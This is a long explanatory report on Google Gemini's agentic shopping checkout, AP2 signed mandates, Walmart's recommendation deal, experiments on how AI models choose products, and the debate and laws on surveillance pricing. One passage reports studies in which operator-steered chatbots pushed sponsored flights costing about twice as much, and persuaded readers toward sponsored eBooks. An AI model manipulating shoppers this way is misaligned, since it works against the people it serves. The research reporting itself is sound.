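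It is harder to say who should pay when the assistant causes the mistake. Suppose Gemini describes a rug as machine-washable, though the store's listing does not, and the shopper washes it and finds out that it isn't. The store made no error, but it is the seller and the shopper's point of contact. Google's merchant requirements include no separate process for this case. The UCP Program Addendum may divide such costs between Google and the retailer, but in the public guide Google only tells retailers to agree to it.

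Google's requirements do not cover disputed charges either. In an ordinary card dispute, the shopper complains to the bank that issued the card, and the bank can take the money back from the merchant through the processor. The merchant can contest this with evidence that the shopper placed the order and received the goods. Native checkout appears to leave that system in place, since the merchant's own processor makes the charge. Google also gives merchants its fraud signals for their own checks, which suggests it expects them to carry much of the risk. One signal shows whether the payment went through 3-D Secure, in which the bank checks the cardholder's identity. For payments that pass this check, card rules often move the cost of fraud from the merchant to the bank.

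### Buying with a tap, or within limits set in advance

In all the purchases so far, a person looks at a final price and presses a button. An agent could also buy without asking again. For example, a shopper might tell it to buy the rug if the price drops below $200 before Friday. The shopper has then approved a set of conditions instead of a particular order. If the agent gets it wrong, the store, the bank and the shopper all need to know exactly what those conditions were.

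Under UCP's August specification, an agent may fill the cart and choose the delivery address, but the shopper normally has to review and place the order on a trusted screen. The exception is a checkout that supports the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for recording what a shopper has authorized. Google introduced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

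AP2 uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature, anyone can check it with the matching public key, and changing the signed text invalidates it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, also from August 2026, applies this to an example order for two $25 items with $4 tax. The store signs the terms, including the $54 total, and the assistant checks that signature before showing the order to the shopper. Once the shopper agrees, the shopper's side signs two records, called mandates.

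The checkout mandate contains the whole order, including the store's signature, and proves to the store what the shopper agreed to buy. The payment mandate shows that the shopper allowed this use of the card, and according to AP2 it is meant for the card network, the bank and whoever stores the card details. The store compares the checkout mandate with its own record of the session, and the processor checks the payment mandate. If anyone had changed the total to $55 along the way, the signatures would no longer match.

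Someone may need to check these records months later, after several companies have stored and copied them. Two computers can write the same order slightly differently, for example with the fields in another sequence, and that alone would make the signature check fail. The extension therefore puts the order into one standard form before signing it.

How much a mandate proves depends on who signs it. In one version, the company running the assistant signs on the shopper's behalf, so the store must trust that company's claim that the shopper agreed. In the other, the shopper's digital wallet signs with a key tied to a credential from a bank or card network. This is better evidence because the company could not have produced the signature alone, but it only works for shoppers who have such a credential.

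The original AP2 design added an intent mandate for purchases made while the shopper is away. The shopper signs the conditions in advance, such as the product, the price limit and the deadline, and the agent can complete the purchase only if the order meets them. Anyone who later disputes a purchase can compare the order with the signed conditions.

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard introduced with Google in March 2026, addresses the same problem. It links the cardholder's identity, the shopper's instructions and the agent's purchase in one signed record. Each company sees only the parts it needs, so a store can check the permission for an order without seeing the rest of what the shopper told the agent. Like AP2, it can show that an agent stayed within its limits, but not that the limits were sensible or that the rug was of good quality.

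Gemini's checkout does not appear to use AP2 or Verifiable Intent. When AP2 is active, the store must sign every reply and reject any order that lacks a checkout mandate. The sample order in Google's April-version guide has no mandate, and the sample session lists only checkout and delivery as capabilities. The guide does not mention Verifiable Intent. Google's help page describes UCP as compatible with AP2, which means a store and an assistant can use the two together, but does not show that Google's checkout does.

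The examples do not rule out a private trial with particular retailers. In the checkout Google has documented, though, the shopper gives permission by tapping "Pay with GPay", and the store's record of that tap is Google's request. Handa and Gupta wrote in January that with UCP "every authorization is backed by cryptographic proof of user consent". This is true of a checkout that uses the AP2 extension, but Google's guide describes one without it.

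## What Walmart's agreement says about Gemini's recommendations

Walmart wrote in its 11 January release that Gemini will "automatically include" the company's "in-store and online products when it's relevant". This statement bears directly on how Gemini picks a handful of products from billions of listings before a shopper can tap "Pay with GPay". Neither company has published the agreement itself, so outsiders have only the release and the interviews around it.

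### What "automatically include" could mean

The reading most favourable to Walmart is guaranteed placement, meaning Gemini must show a Walmart product whenever someone asks about something Walmart sells. The word "automatically" supports this reading, and so does Walmart's example, in which a customer asks for advice on camping equipment and Gemini returns items from Walmart's "large inventory". The example mentions no other shop. The condition "when it's relevant" would hardly limit such a guarantee, since Walmart sells something relevant to most shopping questions.

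The release contains no promise of a position in the list, a minimum number of products or exclusivity. Kang, who interviewed Walmart's David Guggina, wrote that Gemini would respond with items "including those sold at Walmart and Sam's Club if relevant", which implies that other shops' products would appear too. According to a news report on LexisNexis, someone who asks about gear for a ski trip gets items from a participating retailer's inventory. On this reading, Gemini can recommend Walmart's products but can still choose products from other shops.

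The phrase "in-store" suggests that Walmart may also be giving Google better product data. Gemini can recommend a tent at a nearby Walmart only if Walmart tells Google what that store has in stock. Walmart might then appear more often simply because Gemini had more data about its goods. This is an inference, because the release describes no new data feed, but it is consistent with the dozens of new product fields that Google announced the same day.

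The published wording best supports the reading that Walmart's products are eligible for Gemini's recommendations, perhaps with better data behind them. It doesn't support a guarantee that Gemini will recommend them, although the contract may contain one that neither side announced. Walmart did not disclose whether either company pays the other, what happens when a competitor sells the same tent for less, or whether Target and Wayfair have similar terms. It also did not say how often its products appeared in Gemini before the agreement, so there is no public baseline for measuring any change.

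"Relevant" can also have a broad meaning. Walmart expected longer conversations with Gemini to create more chances to suggest products after the first answer. In Kang's example, someone asks how to get a wine stain out of a rug. Gemini would assess whether the person might want to buy something, and could show links to related products at Walmart. Some people would welcome the links, while others would only want cleaning advice. Since Gemini would judge the person's intent, Google presumably controls how readily ordinary questions lead to product suggestions.

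### What a linked account adds

Much of the rest of the offer depends on account linking. A shopper who connects a Walmart or Sam's Club account would get suggestions for complementary items based on past purchases, both online and in stores. For example, if a shopper who bought a tent in a store last summer asks for a camping stove, Walmart could also suggest a lantern.

Walmart wrote that "Walmart will recommend" these extra items. So Gemini would find the stove and Walmart would suggest the lantern, each using different information. The shopper might not notice that the advice came from two companies. According to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, account linking lets Google see a shopper's loyalty information and manage their orders. The page doesn't list past store purchases among the permissions, which is consistent with Walmart keeping that history and making the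 suggestions itself.

Walmart would also combine the order with anything already in the shopper's Walmart or Sam's Club cart, so the stove could go in the same order as detergent added earlier. Members of Walmart+, the company's paid membership programme, and of Sam's Club would keep "all the benefits" of their memberships. This removes a reason to avoid Gemini, since members who lost free delivery by ordering there would go back to Walmart's app.

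Walmart promised to deliver hundreds of thousands of locally selected products in under three hours, and in as little as 30 minutes. That speed comes from Walmart's stores and drivers, not from Gemini, but Gemini could take it into account when recommending products. For someone leaving for a campsite this afternoon, a decent stove that arrives at two o'clock is more useful than a better one that arrives on Thursday. Walmart did not explain whether Gemini would consider delivery times when choosing products or only show them afterwards.

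Walmart's January plan included carts with several items and account linking, which went beyond Google's standard checkout. In November 2026, Google's FAQ for developers still listed both among "upcoming agentic capabilities", although its help page for shoppers already explained how to link an account.

### Where the shopper pays

Google and Walmart described the payment differently on the same day. Google announced a checkout with Google Pay, and it tells merchants in its guidance that customers "will remain in the secure Google Pay flow". Walmart did not mention Google Pay in its release. It said the purchase would take place "within the familiar Walmart and Sam's environments", which Retail Dive (2026) paraphrased as "within Walmart's checkout environment".

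It isn't clear from that weekend's reports who runs the page where shoppers buy. Kang wrote that customers could fill a basket and buy "directly on Gemini, with Walmart handling orders". According to Axios' *Walmart expands AI-powered shopping with Google Gemini* (2026), shoppers purchase "without leaving the chat". Both describe where the shopper is, but a shopper can be inside Gemini while looking at a page that Walmart runs.

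The two accounts could both be true if Walmart planned to use Google's embedded checkout, which shows a store's own checkout page in a frame. Google reserves it for approved merchants with "highly bespoke branding or complex checkout flows", which fits Walmart because it has two membership schemes and carts to merge. Walmart also wrote that it had built the experience. The most likely plan in January was therefore a Walmart checkout shown inside Gemini, while Google's announcement described the default for retailers in general.

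This conclusion rests mainly on Walmart's wording. Retail Dive was probably paraphrasing the release, so its account adds little independent support. The conclusion also leaves open who supplies the card, because a store's embedded page can still use Google Pay for that step. Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, later came to Gemini, which gave Walmart control over more of the purchase. But Google's cart for several retailers, announced in May, lets shoppers pay with Google Pay or move their items to a retailer's site, and eCommerceNews Australia listed Walmart among the first retailers included.

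### How Google says it chooses products

Gemini takes its product information from the Shopping Graph, Google's database of listings. According to Google's *Sources of shopping info*, brands and retailers send names, descriptions, prices, images and reviews through services such as Merchant Center, and Google uses them in search results, advertisements and AI features. Google's *Shopping made easier with the Gemini app* presents the database's size and hourly updates as a reason to trust the answers. At 2 billion updates an hour, though, updating each of the 50 billion listings once would take 25 hours. Some prices in a recommendation may therefore be out of date, which is one reason the store confirms the total at checkout.

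Google's fullest public description of ranking covers the Shopping tab in Search. By default, Google orders these listings by relevance to the search terms, and it personalizes them using recent activity such as earlier searches. If a listing is labeled "Sponsored", "advertiser payment to Google may also influence how items are ranked and grouped". Google warns that the results may leave out some available products. It has not published an equally detailed account for Gemini, which offers recommendations tailored to the user through a feature called Personal Intelligence.

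Google writes, "Ranked lists and info you find in AI Overviews and more aren't sponsored". AI Overviews are the summaries above ordinary search results. "And more" may cover Gemini and AI Mode, but Google doesn't name them. Google was also testing advertisements in AI Mode, including Direct Offers, so the statement can only mean that the unlabelled part of an answer is free of paid placement.

When merchants asked about ranking, Google said that joining the native checkout "doesn't influence how we rank your offers in product listings", though the offers gain a direct purchase option. Google's commitment is clearer than that of OpenAI, which considers checkout when it ranks merchants. An offer with a "Buy" button could still take sales from one with a plain link in the same position, and a retailer that cleans up its product data to join may become easier to find.

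Google's answer does not cover all of the Walmart agreement. It is about native checkout, but Walmart probably planned an embedded checkout. It is also about product listings, but a recommendation in Gemini may be a sentence or a comparison table. The merchants' question also did not cover a separate agreement to include a retailer's products "automatically."

### How AI models pick products in experiments

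Researchers can't see the contract, but they can test what sways a model's choice. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and asked AI models to look at eight products in two rows of four and buy one for a typical person. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In 500 versions of the page per category, the researchers shuffled positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Because the labels were random, a consistent difference in sales must come from the label rather than the product's quality.

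They tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each model they fitted a formula in which every product has a score that depends on its position, labels, price and reviews:

chance of choosing a product = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) for all eight products.

For Gemini, a "Sponsored" label lowered a product's score by 0.263, which multiplies e^(score) by about 0.77. If Gemini would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, it would choose it 7.9% of the time with the label (0.077 ÷ (0.077 + 0.9)). The table gives the results for all three models.

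| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label: 10% chance becomes | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label: 10% chance becomes | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher: 10% chance becomes | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that a move to the top row offsets | about 100% | about 100% | about 17% |

All three models were more likely to choose cheaper products, and price affected Gemini's choices most. According to the fitted formula, a "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of being chosen by Gemini about as much as a 13% price increase did. An advertiser may still gain overall, because buying an ad usually also buys a better position. If all eight products were identical, the formula implies that Gemini would choose the one in the best position about 20% of the time and the one in the worst about 6%.

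Position had an effect even when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, which is closer to how Gemini receives listings. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry and Gemini the third. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce this effect. This matters for the Walmart agreement because whoever orders the list can influence the result. A retailer that Google's systems moved up the list could gain sales even if Gemini followed neutral instructions.

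The exact numbers won't apply to today's Gemini. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. The experiment also made the model choose one product without any details about the shopper, while a person using Gemini can ask for four options and change their mind.

#### Does a model favour Walmart by name?

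*Source Preference in the Wild*, by Song, Park and colleagues (2026), is more directly relevant to Walmart. They asked 12 models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, to choose from real web search results for 1,500 shopping requests with specific requirements. They then compared products from different sites that met the same requirements. To remove the effect of position, they repeated each search with the results rotated so that every product appeared once in each position.

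All 12 models favoured Walmart. Gemini 3.7 Flash selected Walmart's products about 11 percentage points more often than those of an average site, compared with 6 points for Amazon. Only two models favoured Target, which was also one of Google's partners on the checkout standard. The models came from several companies, most of which have no part in Google's agreement with Walmart, so frequent Walmart recommendations in Gemini are not evidence that the agreement influences them.

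The site's name alone affected Gemini's choices. When the researchers swapped the site names on pairs of products and left the titles and descriptions unchanged, Gemini chose a product 38.5 percentage points more often under the name of a site it favoured than under one it avoided. Across the models and the three kinds of search in the study, a product from a favoured site typically beat one from an avoided site 68% of the time despite meeting one requirement fewer. When the worse product came from the avoided site instead, it won only 2% of the time.

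Song and colleagues traced part of this to missing information. If a request mentioned a budget and a listing had no price, models sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, the favoured shop's advantage shrank by 3 to 28 percentage points in all five of the models they tested this way, none of them Gemini. To show how training could create such a bias, they also trained three smaller models on choices between shops with invented names, in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then tended to choose that shop when the products were equally good.

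#### What sellers can do with a description

Retailers write much of the text that Gemini reads about their products. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping model, without inventing features. Gemini then bought that product 4.8 percentage points more often on average. Across all three models, most of the rewrites had no clear effect, but a few had large ones. In one test, Gemini bought a phone cover 23.6 points more often.

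*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured the effect of such wording in money. The researchers showed models two equivalent products, added a sentence such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" to one, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. In six tests, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset the sentence ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The study's 113,472 trials did not include a Gemini model, so these figures are only a guide to what better product text might earn Walmart on Gemini.

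#### The Gemini that shoppers actually use

Most of these tests used the models' programming interfaces, and the consumer app can behave differently. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to Gemini, ChatGPT and AI Overviews, three times each, through the pages that ordinary users see (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). They sent the same questions to Gemini's programming interface a fraction of a second later. For a given question, the two versions of Gemini shared an average of only 14.8% of their cited websites.

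Gemini's recommendations also changed when the researchers repeated a question. On average, two answers to the same question had 29% of their combined products in common. For comparison, two lists of five products that share two have an overlap of 25%, because two of their eight different products appear on both lists. The true overlap between Gemini's answers is somewhat higher than 29%, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. A single screenshot full of Walmart products, or without any, is therefore poor evidence about Walmart's agreement.

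The audit could not observe the agreement's effects either, because the researchers used logged-out sessions in the Netherlands, which is not on Google's list of countries with Gemini shopping, and did not test AI Mode. Detecting special treatment would require many repeated searches from the US, ideally from before and after Walmart's products came to Gemini, and a comparison with similar retailers that have no agreement. Even a sudden rise in Walmart recommendations might come from better stock data rather than a promise by Google.

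### The case for Walmart's place in the answers, and the case against

Retailers argue that a recommendation is more useful if the shopper can act on it. Guggina told Axios that Walmart was "collapsing the distance between 'I want it' and 'I have it'". A list of excellent camping stoves does not help much if half are out of stock, and Walmart can supply current prices, local stock and delivery within hours. The experiments by Song and colleagues give this argument some independent support. Models relied more on a shop's reputation when prices were missing, so accurate data from retailers could also make recommendations fairer to less famous shops, but only if the other shops supply equally good data.

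Critics worry that an adviser with a commercial tie will start to act like a salesperson. Manic (2026) makes a related complaint in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*: Walmart decides which of its products Meta's assistant, Muse, can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how that list is ranked. Walmart also built its own part of the experience in Gemini, so shoppers there might likewise see only the products left after two companies have made their selections.

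There is good evidence that models will push products when their operator asks. Wu and colleagues gently steered 23 models towards sponsored flights, and most of them recommended one that cost about twice as much as the alternative, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). People respond to this kind of steering too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent readers browsed a real catalogue and picked an eBook to keep. Sponsored books sold substantially better when a chatbot was told to persuade people to choose them than when they appeared high in ordinary search results. The readers did not seem to regret their choice, though the test of regret was fairly blunt. When offered a dollar in place of the book, those the chatbot had steered were not significantly more likely to take the money, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence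 Channel* (2026).

No public evidence shows that Google gives Gemini such instructions on Walmart's behalf, and its policy on unsponsored lists suggests that it does not. The critics have a stronger point about disclosure, because advertisements carry a label, while an agreement to include a retailer's products may not need one if the retailer doesn't pay for placement. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people trusted the AI less when a product they had explicitly asked for carried an advertising notice, because the AI seemed less neutral. An assistant's owner therefore has a reason to prefer commercial ties that don't require a notice, whether or not Google has acted on it.

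Shoppers have some defence against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short instructions that users could add to a request. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The study did not show whether this would work in Gemini. Asking Gemini to compare a Walmart stove with two from other shops, by total price and delivery date, would at least show the shopper some alternatives.

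## The dispute over prices, upselling and shopper data

Lindsay Owens, who runs the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group in Washington, criticised Google's plan the day the company announced it. "Big/bad news for consumers," she wrote on X, according to Storyboard18's *Google's AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of surveillance pricing*. She said the plan included "personalized upselling", by which she meant analysing people's chats with Google's AI and using them to overcharge. PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate* reported that she called the project "an NSA for capitalism", after the American spy agency, and warned that merging search history, chats and retailers' data "could create the ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze".

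Owens based her case more on Google's plans than on the checkout itself. UCP's public roadmap listed a future feature that would let businesses make "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context". Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, later quoted the same line in a letter to Google. Storyboard18 reported that Owens also relied on Pichai's speech at the retail convention, in which he described loyalty pricing and a "new member" price that a shop could offer on the spot. Steven Liss, who runs ads in AI search, replied to her that upselling suits users better than an ad for a rival brand. Owens answered that UCP's "proposed eventual capabilities" seemed to go further than that.

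The roadmap line is vague enough to support both readings, because "user context" could mean that the shopper has a large dining room or is worried about money.

### An upsell, a discount and a surcharge

Much of the argument conflated practices that affect shoppers differently. Suppose a shop sells a washable rug for $200 on its website, and three people ask Gemini for one.

For example, a shopper named Ana mentions to Gemini that she has just bought a house. Gemini shows her a $200 rug and also a wool one for $320. Suggesting the more expensive rug is an upsell. Each rug's price is the same for every shopper, and Ana can ignore the suggestion.

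Ben says he might wait for the sales, and sees the $200 rug for $160. He gets a personal discount.

Carla says she has guests coming on Saturday, and the shop charges her $230 for the $200 rug. She pays a personal surcharge.

*Your Data, Their Profit* (Owens, 2026), written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in August, defined surveillance pricing as "charging different people different prices for the same item based on personal data". Ben's discount and Carla's surcharge both fit this definition, but Ana's upsell does not, even though she may end up spending the most. Megan Gray, a former lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made the same distinction in January in *Big Tech’s AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for ‘Surveillance Pricing’ Laws* (Swant, 2026): "Upselling is not the same thing as surveillance pricing." Gray has criticized Google's ad labels,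 but she thought it was too early to know whether the company was doing anything seriously deceptive.

### Google's reply

Google replied on X within two days that the "claims around pricing are inaccurate". It said it strictly prohibits merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites. It described upselling as a standard way for retailers to show people premium options, denied that it was about overcharging, and said users always choose what to buy. It added that Direct Offers, its advertising pilot, lets merchants cut a price or add an extra such as free shipping but "cannot be used to raise prices".

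According to Storyboard18, Google told TechCrunch that Business Agent, the chat that answers questions on a brand's behalf in Search, cannot use data about an individual to change a retailer's prices. Google told Swant that UCP is only meant to make the prices in its AI products match retailers' own listings.

Google's price rule bars a shop from charging more through Google than on its own site. It forbids Carla's surcharge, provided the shop's site shows everyone $200. It allows Ben's discount, and it doesn't affect Ana's upsell, because the wool rug costs $320 on the site too.

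The rule could allow even the surcharge if the shop's own website recognizes Carla and shows her $230, because the $230 price in Gemini would then be no higher than the price on the site. Google did not explain whose view of the site it uses for the comparison.

The ceiling also rises whenever the shop raises its list price, and personal discounts can give it a reason to do that. Suppose another rug costs the shop $120 to supply. Six shoppers would pay up to $220 for it, and ten would pay no more than $160. If everyone has to pay the same price, the shop does better at $160, where it makes 16 × $40 = $640, than at $220, where it makes 6 × $100 = $600. So everyone pays $160. If the shop can find the ten bargain hunters and show the discount only to them, it can raise the list price to $220 and make

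6 × $100 + 10 × $40 = $1,000.

Six people pay $60 more than before. No price on Google is higher than the price on the retailer's own site, and the only personalized price is a discount.

If there were five bargain hunters instead of ten, the shop would have charged everyone $220 even before it could offer discounts. The discount would then let five more people buy the rug without raising the price for the other six. Competition matters too, since the six may find a similar rug for less elsewhere, and Gemini is quite good at that kind of search. But Google's claim that an offer cannot raise prices is true only of the offer itself, and being able to make such offers could still lead a shop to raise its regular price.

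Owens objected to the rule on other grounds, telling the senators that shoppers cannot rely on Google to police retailers because retailers are its paying customers. PPC Land pointed out that the rule is a policy and that the technology would also allow a different one. Google does have some reason to enforce the rule, because shoppers who keep finding lower prices on the retailer's own site will stop buying through Gemini.

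Until the shopper taps to pay, the documented checkout gives a shop little information for personalization beyond the delivery area. But location can be enough to vary prices. Owens cited a 2015 investigation that found The Princeton Review charged more for test preparation in ZIP codes with large Asian populations. A linked account would give the shop more information, as would a note about the shopper's budget, which UCP permits.

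### Direct Offers

Direct Offers is the part of Google's announcement closest to what Owens described, because it uses shopper data to decide who sees a lower price. Srinivasan (2026) explained in *New tech and tools for retailers* that the retailer enters an offer in its ad campaign settings, and Google's AI determines when the offer is relevant enough to show in AI Mode. The first participants included Petco, e.l.f. Cosmetics, Samsonite, Rugs USA and some Shopify merchants.

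Google's model decides when to show a Direct Offer using signals from the shopper's conversation and clicks, according to CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered ‘Direct Offers’ for retailers*. Keywords do not trigger the offers and there is no conventional auction, according to *Agentic Commerce*, by the marketing agency Accelerated Digital Media. The agency also quoted Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison with advertisers, as telling advertisers, "You don't need to guess who needs a discount".

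This appeals to retailers because a discount is wasted on someone who would have paid full price. But a shopper who sounds determined to buy could get a worse deal than one who hesitates. Google has not said whether its offers work this way. Swant noted that its January statements omitted which data determines who sees an offer and how Google would explain that decision to users. The "Sponsored deal" label identifies the offer as an advertisement but does not disclose that other shoppers viewing the same product may not see the offer.

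Groundwork and the pollster Data for Progress found that 72% of Americans would accept smaller average discounts to keep their personal data out of pricing, according to Owens. Groundwork campaigns on this issue. People also find it easier to turn down an average discount in a poll than to turn down 20% off a specific item they already want.

On 20 May, Google announced in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) that it was expanding the pilot. Search Engine Land's *Google expands Direct Offers with AI-generated bundles, native checkout and travel deals* (2026) reported that brands would soon be able to upload giveaways, local coupons and product bundles as well as discounts. Gemini would put together a personalized offer within limits that the advertiser sets. Google was also adding native checkout and travel offers. Google's product page, *Direct Offers*, now describes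 the format as running in AI Mode and Search.

Bundles make the price rule harder to check. If Gemini offers one shopper a rug, a pad and a stain remover together for $230, the shop's website may not sell the same bundle, so the shopper would have to add up three separate prices to compare.

### Letters from Congress

Warren wrote to Pichai on 3 February with twelve questions and asked for answers by 17 February. In several of them, she asked what data Google and the retailers would give each other, how they would get shoppers' consent, and whether Google would combine Gemini chats with retailers' data or with data from Search, Gmail and Maps.

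Warren asked whether Google or its partners would show individuals different prices and, if not, how Google would prevent this. She also asked how retailers would decide who gets special discounts, and whether Google's contracts require the same price on Google as on the retailer's site. Most of her other questions were about recommendations. She asked whether "user context" includes health, financial or location data, whether Gemini would tell users when an upselling goal or an ad had prompted a suggestion, and how users could opt out. She also asked how Google would treat products from retailers outside UCP, and who would audit the system.

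No reply from Google appears to be public. Google is not obliged to answer a letter from one senator, but the letter's questions about individual prices and contracts directly address the gaps in the price rule.

Some claims in the letter go further than their sources. Warren wrote that Google "has admitted" it will use sensitive data, such as health and financial information, to help retailers upsell. Her footnote links to Google's post on X. In that post, as PPC Land reproduced it, Google defends upselling but does not mention health or financial data.

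She also quoted UCP's documentation on account linking, where something "should be hidden in the consent screen shown to the user". Warren took this to mean that Google wants to hide the shopper's ability to choose which retailer data to share, and her office repeated this as a Google plan in *Warren Sounds the Alarm on Google’s New AI Shopping Partnerships* (2026). But account linking works through lists of technical permissions, and the instruction may only mean that the screen should show one plain request instead of a long list. A single request is easier to read, but shoppers who can only accept or refuse the whole list have less control than those who can choose item by item.

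Warren's other fear was tacit collusion, in which shops keep prices high without ever agreeing to, for instance because each shop's software learns to avoid price cuts that rivals would match. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust group, raised a similar concern with Swant. UCP as published connects assistants to shops, not shops to one another, so it is not an obvious channel for collusion. Shops can already watch each other's prices online.

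In May, the top Democrat on a House committee asked Walmart, Target, Costco and 22 other retailers whether and how they use personal data to set individual prices (Grande, 2026, *House Dem Probes Retailers' Use Of Surveillance Pricing*). The questions were about retail pricing in general, but they matter for Gemini because the retailer sets the price there too.

### The rules in December 2026

No federal law specifically bans personalized pricing, and the FTC has said that it lacks the authority to ban it in all circumstances, as Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* notes. On 19 August the agency proposed a policy that would require businesses to disclose personalized pricing "clearly and conspicuously" and name the types of data they use. FOX 9's *What is personalized pricing?* explains that businesses that fail to do so could be breaking the existing law against unfair and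 deceptive practices. The National Retail Federation responded that it would keep defending loyalty programmes and personalized offers.

States and cities have moved faster, but most of their bans are narrow or not yet in effect. The table is based on Greenberg Traurig's survey and, for the cities, Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026).

| Place | What the rule does | Status |
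|---|---|---|
| New York State | Requires a notice when an algorithm sets a price using the shopper's personal data | In force since 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Stops large food stores and food delivery services from using personal data to charge a shopper more for untaxed food | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans personalized prices in retail, except for many kinds of discount | Starts 1 July 2027 |
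| New Jersey | Bans the use of personal data to vary prices of groceries and household basics, with exceptions | Starts 1 August 2027 |
| Seattle | Bans surveillance pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Bans surveillance pricing, but allows genuine discounts and loyalty programmes | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) gives an earlier date for Connecticut, 1 February 2027, but the state revised its law several times and the later act sets the date in July.

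Maryland's rule would apply to a Walmart supermarket in the state that sells food through Gemini, but not to a rug seller. New Jersey's law is broader in that it covers personalized price cuts as well as increases. Shoppers there will also be able to sue for triple damages.

New York's notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The state can seek up to $1,000 per violation, and the law has survived a free-speech challenge from the National Retail Federation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). Whoever sets the price must give the notice, and in Gemini's checkout that is the shop. With Direct Offers, the retailer sets the discount and Google's AI selects who sees it, so it is debatable whether an algorithm has "set" the price. When Swant asked how the law applies to AI shopping, the senator who sponsored it did not answer the question,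 and the state attorney general's office declined to give specifics.

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill, the One Fair Price Act, on 4 June. It would stop businesses from using data such as purchase history, browsing history or income to set individual prices, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Fines would reach $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, or the profit from the violation if that is greater, ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All* reports. The ban would start 180 days after Hochul signs the bill. She was still deciding on 19 November, according to Clark's *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (2026).

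The argument in Albany is largely about people like Ben. The Business Council of New York State, which is paying for a six-figure campaign against the bill, says the bill would stop companies from offering certain discounts to particular customers. Attorney General Letitia James, whose office helped write the bill, disputes this. The bill exempts "bona fide custom discounts", but Greenberg Traurig warns that most businesses might have to give every member of a loyalty programme the same benefits. A discount that appears only when Google's AI predicts that a shopper needs one would be hard to fit within that exemption. Hochul could also sign the bill on condition that legislators amend it in January, and its supporters worry that she will use the amendments to weaken it.

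These pricing laws would not help with Ana's wool rug, since everyone pays the same price for it. For cases like hers, Owens proposed requiring an AI agent that spends a person's money to act in that person's interest and disclose conflicts, as a broker or lawyer must. Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill along these lines, the AI AGENT Act, in June.

### Whether Gemini has overcharged anyone

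There is no publicly documented case of a shopper paying a personalized higher price through Gemini's checkout. In August, seven months after her first warning, Owens gave the Senate a hypothetical example rather than a documented case. In her example, a parent asks Gemini about a child's fever and tells it to order a thermometer and medicine, and Gemini detects the urgency and charges more.

The example does not closely match the checkout Google has documented. Google does not allow the buy button on medicines, and the shop sets the price of the thermometer, so Google would have to tell the shop about the fever before it could affect the price. The example better describes what a future agent could do if the same company held the conversation and set the price.

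Smalley calls public evidence of surveillance pricing "limited" even outside AI, but there is some. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit over prices that differed depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in the parking lot. A San Francisco news outlet found a New York hotel room listed at more than $800 a night for people browsing from San Francisco and $318 for people in Kansas City. Owens testified that companies selling pricing tools told the FTC their methods could raise a client's revenue by 2 to 5%. Those companies have an obvious reason to give a high figure.

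The reporter behind the hotel story changed the browser's location and compared prices. Someone could test Gemini similarly by having two accounts ask for the same rug at the same moment and for the same ZIP code, after only one has mentioned guests on Saturday. The test would need many repetitions because a price can change between two requests for ordinary reasons. Few shoppers could do this alone, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. But organized groups can do it. Consumer Reports and Groundwork exposed Instacart's price tests on grocery orders shortly before Google's announcement.

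Regulators can also ask for records that shoppers can't see. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices, Smalley reported. The answers from Walmart and Target could show whether either charges shoppers different prices on its own site, which Google's price rule does not rule out.

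## The first live purchases and Walmart's results in ChatGPT, February to April 2026

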